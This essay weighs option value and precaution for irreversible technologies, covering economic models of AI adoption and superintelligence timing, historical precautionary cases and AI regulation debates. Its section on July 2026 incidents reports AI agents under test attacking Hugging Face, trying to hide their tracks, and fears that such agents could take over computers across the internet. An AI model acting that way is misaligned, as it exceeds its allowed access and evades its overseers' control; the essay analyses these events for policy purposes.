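In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knew how much preserving it would be worth. Nobody can restore a wilderness after developing it, but preserving it leaves both choices open. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

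The OECD defines option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists also call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose that a technology yields 10 in each of two periods. With probability p it is harmful, and then adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 100. Adopting it now is worth 20 − 100p on average, so it looks worthwhile whenever p is below 20%. Now suppose that researchers will discover the truth by the second period whatever happens. A government that waits gives up the first 10, but it can then adopt the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 10(1 − p). Waiting is better when

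10(1 − p) > 20 − 100p

90p > 10

p > 11.1%

Between 11% and 20%, adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better than both. At 15%, for example, adopting now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5.

Restrictions can also be irreversible. The OECD's examples of irreversible spending include equipment that serves only one purpose, such as a fishing fleet. A rule that made every factory install special filters would be hard to reverse once the factories had paid for them, so waiting to impose the rule could have option value too.

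### What if only use reveals the harm?

The argument for waiting depends on information arriving whether or not anyone goes ahead, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If only use reveals the harm, a government that waits will lose 10 and know no more in the second period than in the first. It should therefore adopt the technology now if p is below 20% and never adopt it otherwise.

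A small pilot can be better than either. Suppose that a tenth of the eventual users try the technology in the first period. They gain 1 in total. If it is harmful they lose 10, but everyone else then knows not to adopt it. The pilot is worth

1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 20p

| Probability of harm | Adopt now | Wait, if time reveals the truth | Wait, if only use does | Run a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
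| 5% | 15 | 9.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 30% | −10 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | −40 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

If only use reveals the harm, the pilot is the best choice for any p between about 11% and 55%, so it can be worth running even when the technology is more likely than not to be harmful. But if researchers could learn whether the technology is harmful just by waiting, this pilot is never the best choice, because it exposes its users to a danger that would have been discovered anyway.

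The pilot also has to be likely to detect the harm, because otherwise the government could adopt a dangerous technology in the second period. In this example, a pilot that detected the harm less than 56% of the time would never be the best choice. Many real pilots are too small or too short to detect rare or slow harms that reliably.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first choose between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it in a controlled setting, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing developers for the expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each believes.

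### Does future learning always justify caution now?

The example allows only a few choices, but many real decisions are about quantities, such as how much of a gas to emit while scientists study its effects. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a good whose use today may cause damage later, and asked whether people should use less of it now if they expect scientists to learn more about the damage.

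Expecting better science has two opposite effects. People who will know more later can adapt better, so using the product today is less risky for them. But keeping their options open is also more useful, because they will be able to respond more precisely. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

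In economists' most common welfare functions, the number γ describes how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. In these functions, the condition Gollier and colleagues found holds only if γ is below 1, and many economists think it is higher. Expecting better science in the future is therefore not automatically a reason for more caution today. This result covers only the effect of expecting to learn, and a society with a high γ could still be very cautious for other reasons.

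*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

### Gradual adoption of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one such as generative AI. Their main assumptions are:

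- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may lead to a disaster, at an unknown time.
- The damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become.
- Some sectors that are using it when disaster strikes will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might not be able to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.
- Society learns about the danger as time passes, however many sectors use the technology.

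Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will cause one. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is capable of causing a disaster, and that if it is, the chance of one is 10% per year. After 10 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%. It is therefore best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should be slow at first and speed up later.

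A more surprising result is that, after an initial period, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that its potential damage grows faster. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. The first reason doesn't apply if the worst possible accident stays the same size as the technology becomes more productive. The model also assumes that the harm from a disaster would exceed what the technology yields.

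Companies that would bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A government that can't set such taxes can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. They advise caution about all these results, which depend on their assumptions.

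Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the last assumption in the list. He calls learning from the passage of time "lab learning". His own model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of potential users who have adopted AI, so people learn nothing about harms in that period if nobody uses it.

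Suppose that full adoption yields 10 per period, does 40 of damage per period if AI is harmful, and is reversible. If the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, adopting AI fully now is worth

10 − 40p + 0.9 × 10(1 − p) = 19 − 49p

which is positive for any p below 39%. Above 25%, society should expect a loss in the first period, but it is worth accepting because of what people will learn. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only when p is below about 15%. Between 15% and 29%, partial adoption is best, and above that it is better not to start. (These thresholds follow from Gans's payoffs. Some of the formulas printed in his January 2024 draft do not.)

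The two models disagree mainly about how people learn about harms, which differs from one harm to another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, names misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. However, researchers can test whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory biology before its release. Gans's model assumes that full use reveals a harm within one period, which would have been far too optimistic for asbestos. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing development.

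### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so in this model the extra year is worth having.

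As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, which is more than the gain, so society should never use the AI. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up".

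His second model avoids having to guess the risk. It calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction that would be worth accepting, depending on what AI provides if all goes well:

| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
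| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, the welfare a person can get from a year's consumption has a limit, and Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption is not worth much risk of extinction. Longer lives can be worth more risk, because they add years of life, which are also what people would lose through extinction. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

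Giving the future more weight can also raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. When Jones gave the future much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not extend life, because extinction would destroy more of what people valued. It rose from 30% to 91% if AI did extend life, because all the later generations would live longer too.

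Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. The original results contained a coding error, and with the corrected code, a pause was best in some cases.

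### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best for people alive today to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now instead of never increases life expectancy if the chance of failure, x, satisfies

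(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% would be acceptable on that measure. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. An average person has about a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk of failure is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But someone who dies while waiting loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the wait also lowers the average person's chance of that life by about 2 percentage points (2.5% × 80%). The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is short. The table shows Bostrom's results for different starting risks.

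| Annual reduction in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Longer delays become attractive if each future year counts for 3% less than the one before. For example, with a 50% risk and no safety progress, this discounting changes the advice from launching now to never launching.

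Bostrom then assumes that safety research would go fastest just after developers had built the system but before they released it, because researchers could study the system itself. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. These assumptions favour developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

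Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, so the launch date depends on the results. In one scenario, testing increases the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increases the risk. By his measure of welfare, people are better off with the tests in both scenarios.

### The ethical premise and the guesses

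Nobody has measured the 1,400 years, the starting risk or the rate of safety progress. The 1,400-year guess matters less than it seems. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise leaves them with 40. Life expectancy after a success is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%, which is still very high.

The ethical premise affects the timing much more. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, so the main harm from waiting is that some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the aim were instead to maximise the chance that humanity survives, the harm from waiting would be the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Suppose that this risk is 0.1% a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's version.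 If the risk from AI falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is 79 years, whereas in Bostrom's version it is best to launch now.

The 0.1% is another guess, but the risk of extinction from other causes would have to be about 2.4% a year to bring the delay back to 8 months. So, at least for this starting risk, whether the delay is months or decades depends largely on the premise, and its exact length depends on the guesses about safety progress. Even from humanity's point of view, though, some gambles may be worth taking. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be rational.

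*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a different harm of waiting, the danger that existing AI systems pose during a pause. In its simplest case, an extra month of research is worthwhile if it removes more danger from later development than existing systems add during that month. The calculation changes if computing power keeps growing, because a laboratory that waits will have more computing power when it resumes development.

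Jones's results also depend on ethical judgments and guesses. Economists can estimate γ from people's choices about money and small risks, but applying that estimate to extinction is an ethical decision, and so is how much weight to give future generations. The growth rate and the halving of the death rate are guesses about what AI will do.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's premise, pointing out that people alive today care about future generations, so a calculation based only on their own wellbeing leaves out much of what they want. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as the terminally ill, but it doesn't risk everyone's life. This difference seems a good reason to want broad consent even if Bostrom's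 arithmetic is right.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader wrote that the paper's premise determines its answer. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the premise as a complete ethical view, but that working out what it implies is still useful. Other readers pointed out that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including these would lower the acceptable risk. Some asked why ordinary medical research couldn't extend lives instead. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would justify waiting longer, and his paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall before superintelligence is launched.

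Bostrom doesn't think his results support any particular policy on their own, partly because a real pause could move development to less careful countries, let computing power build up and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities afterwards, or become permanent. The risk of a permanent pause reduces option value for any technology, since waiting is useful only if the government will later go ahead when the evidence is good. In the two-period example with a 15% chance of harm, waiting is worth 8.5 and adopting now is worth 5, so adopting now would be better if the delay had more than about a 41% chance of becoming permanent.

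## What have scientists and governments done when harm was only predicted?

In July 1974 biologists asked one another to pause certain experiments that had harmed nobody, and within ten years most of that work was routine. Scientists have since issued a similar warning about mirror bacteria, and governments are deciding how far to restrict AI. The people making these decisions have asked for very different amounts of evidence of harm, and usually very little evidence of benefits.

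### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, so many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

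The next year Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile science. According to Berg, researchers complied.

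In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They had almost no data on the hazard, so they ranked experiments by a rough guess at their danger and set precautions to match. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Most experiments could resume on these terms, but the most dangerous ones would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a list of prohibited experiments. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and halted some of the work at Harvard for several months, until a panel of residents recommended allowing it with a few extra conditions.

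In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not plausibly become an epidemic disease. Biologists also discovered that year that extra stretches of DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a stray animal gene would be unlikely to work in bacteria. Government researchers then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and several more times by 1982, when the first human insulin made by bacteria went on sale.

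The specific fears about K-12 were probably a false alarm, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. But the mistake did little damage. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the stricter containment a few years. The guidelines also allowed the experiment that did most to discredit the fears, because researchers could run it in a sealed laboratory. The experiment was possible only because they could use a mouse virus in place of a human one.

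Asilomar is a weaker model for disputes about misuse. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, and nearly everyone attending understood the experiments and wanted to resume them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short stretches of DNA, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should. Their argument, set out at length in a technical report of about 300 pages, runs roughly as follows:

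1. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would often fail to notice a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it.
3. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.
4. It could therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

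Adamala and her colleagues thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, but that work on mirror molecules continue. Several of them, including Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Laboratory work supports parts of the argument. For example, mirror proteins resist the enzymes that break down ordinary proteins, and they provoke weak antibody responses. As with the heart drugs, the last step is uncertain, because no one can test whether a mirror bacterium would grow in an animal without first making one. Sceptics point out that it would find little it could eat. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who builds mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life is a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful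 research. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared the warning to banning the transistor because of cybercrime decades later.

Ellington's comparison is weak because a ban on mirror bacteria alone would give up little, unlike a ban on something like the transistor. The main practical benefit anyone has proposed is drugs that last longer in the body, and chemists can make mirror drugs without the bacteria. Suppose the harm is 10,000 and a restriction prevents half of it at a direct cost of 5, with society giving up nothing else. Under the threshold formula for restrictions, the restriction is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 5 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.1%.

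That reasoning gets weaker the earlier the ban applies. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make such drugs much more cheaply, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell still to be made. Scientists disagree about whether to build one. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells in 2025, but a moratorium on cells does not settle whether to build the ribosome.

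### How courts draw the line

Courts have had to decide how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on a predicted harm. Two of their decisions set different tests.

In 1998 the European Union withdrew its approval of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to bacteria in people, and that a related human medicine would then stop working. Nobody had shown that this had harmed a patient, and the EU's scientific committee saw no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the decision in court.

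The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban on virginiamycin in 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). It held that regulators may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture, but may act before anyone has fully proved the danger if the best available science gives adequate support. They may also reject their own advisers' conclusion if they give scientific reasons of comparable weight. Denmark, which had banned the drug earlier in 1998, later provided some evidence for the first step of the argument. The share of one gut bacterium in its chickens that resisted virginiamycin fell from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. It is much harder to establish whether the ban spared any patient.

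The US Supreme Court was more demanding in 1980, when it struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level was known to be safe, but it had little evidence about harm at or below 10. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. He considered a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well call a one in a thousand chance of death from petrol fumes significant. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions.

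OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The evidence for the second rule was much stronger. But William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that limit during the nine years of delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

Stevens's test is hard to apply when it is uncertain whether a danger exists at all, as with most catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a chemical is deadly to everyone who breathes it and a 97% chance that it is harmless. Each worker then faces a 3% risk of death, thirty times the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. Yet it is not "more likely than not" that the chemical is dangerous. The *Pfizer* test works better here because it requires only that the science behind the 3% be adequate. The benzene decision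 interprets one US statute, so it does not stop a legislature from regulating AI on weaker evidence.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. Opponents said the danger was unproven. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

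Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisted that any solution be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill singled out large models, even those not used for anything risky, and ignored smaller specialised ones. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He added that the veto left companies with only voluntary commitments.

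Lofgren questioned how likely harm was, while Newsom's complaint about size mostly concerned whether the bill would prevent much of it. More evidence of danger would not have answered Newsom, because it would not have made the bill better targeted. Nobody could have answered Lofgren with deployment data, since the bill was meant for models more capable than those in use.

### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

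Around the time of the veto, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others published an essay calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues replied that a large class of rules should come before the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them document, test and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

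They list 15 such rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They argue that without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to write their worries down, since an opposing lawyer can later use an engineer's email about a design flaw in court. They quote legal advice warning companies of this risk.

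Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers, to which they reply that the burden is far lighter than that of substantive rules and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that paperwork will lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier regulation was needed, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about what it is consuming.

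The second reply is convincing. The first is incomplete, because a rule that imposes only a small burden may still not be worthwhile. In the threshold example, the possible harm is 1,000. A reporting rule that imposes a burden of 1, gives up none of the technology's benefits and prevents 5% of the harm is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 1 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 2%. That is not much lower than the 3% for the milder restriction in the original example. The value of process rules therefore depends heavily on whether someone reads the reports and acts on them. If nobody does, the rules could create the false sense of security that Newsom feared.

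Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 essay's recommendations were vague and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, though it does not show that the argument was wrong. The two sides soon moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the essay published in *Science*, argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts should prompt governments to speed up that work.

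After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the California report in June 2025. Because the science of AI is immature, they count comparisons with past industries, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred. They recommend considering marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

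By this standard, the evidence had grown since the veto. Some companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, and Google reported that a model had crossed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Because both results came from the companies' own tests, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish what they know and outsiders check it.

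Three states have since passed similar laws. The New York details come from the news site The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | What large developers must produce |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
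| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. All three mainly regulate process, and none depends on a finding that catastrophe is likely. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit in which someone outside the company checks what it reports.

### Resilience or restriction

The harder dispute is about substantive rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their strategy, which they call resilience, is to act now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. They reject nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI through licences or bans on openly released models. They write that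 it might help to contain a superintelligent system, but that it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They do support transparency, incident reports and other policies that seek evidence, so they disagree little with Casper and colleagues.

They returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had written that AI might justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention, and say that the more of them a policy has, the stronger its justification should be:

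- It restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

They argue that controls on nuclear weapons worked, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so limiting who can get powerful AI would take ever stricter controls. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They propose instead paying people to find software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help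 whether or not an attacker used AI.

This is a strong argument about misuse, but it has two weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs, so the choice may be between imperfect restrictions and defences that nobody pays for. Resilience also assumes that society will survive the first failure well enough to learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for most cyberattacks but not for mirror bacteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also recommends resilience, but warns against using it to excuse risks that someone could have prevented at the source. It suggests asking of any proposal whether the evidence that could change our minds is likely to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

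In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes a law restricting AI developers. It has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei adds that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued.

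In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project say they think this is too little. They want to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Their model predicts that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. They stress that these median estimates are very uncertain.

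Amodei's waiting period is only moderately extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test. It is precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way, and it would burden the companies whose systems might get out of control. Requiring a licence because users might commit crimes with a model meets a second criterion of the test, since it burdens a company for what other people do.

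*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In July, the first version of the FRONTIER Act was instead meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

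| Bill | Who tests the models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The regulator can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

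The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

### The incidents of July 2026 as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the website Hugging Face, and writers with very different views cited the attack in support of their positions. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet. In a letter to the US Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition cites that summer's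 incidents as grounds for binding safety standards and adds that companies had not been fully open about what their unreleased models had done.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) attribute the attack mainly to a failure of security. They write that known methods of control would have prevented it, but OpenAI did not use them. They also think the attack supports their view that dangers from AI appear gradually, because the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. But they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and therefore how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

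Others object to calling the agents "rogue". Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the term hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who adopt the term risk supplying the company with a defence.

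The attack does less to settle these disagreements than the writers might wish. An attack like this was fairly likely whether the deeper problem is the agents' aims or the company's carelessness, so it does little to favour either explanation. It probably took both. The attack also doesn't show that dangers will always appear gradually. An agent that hid its tracks well would not be among the known cases, so those cases will make agents look clumsy.

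The attack does show that leading developers could not be relied on to contain their own tests. That supports outside inspection, and the two sides nearly agree on this point. Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, and they see standards for how companies are run as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that people can study. If he is right, researchers would learn more from a delay now than from the same delay in 2023, which is a better argument for waiting than the size of the danger alone.

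### What each decision asked of the benefits

| Decision | Claimed benefit | Evidence of benefit that anyone had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | New knowledge and, later, medicines | None; the Asilomar statement said there was no practical application yet |
| Mirror bacteria | Longer-lasting drugs | Whether the drugs need the bacteria |
| Virginiamycin | Faster-growing farm animals | Whether farmers could manage without it |
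| Benzene limit | Fewer deaths from leukaemia | Proof of a significant risk that the limit would reduce |
| State AI laws | Faster science and growth | None |

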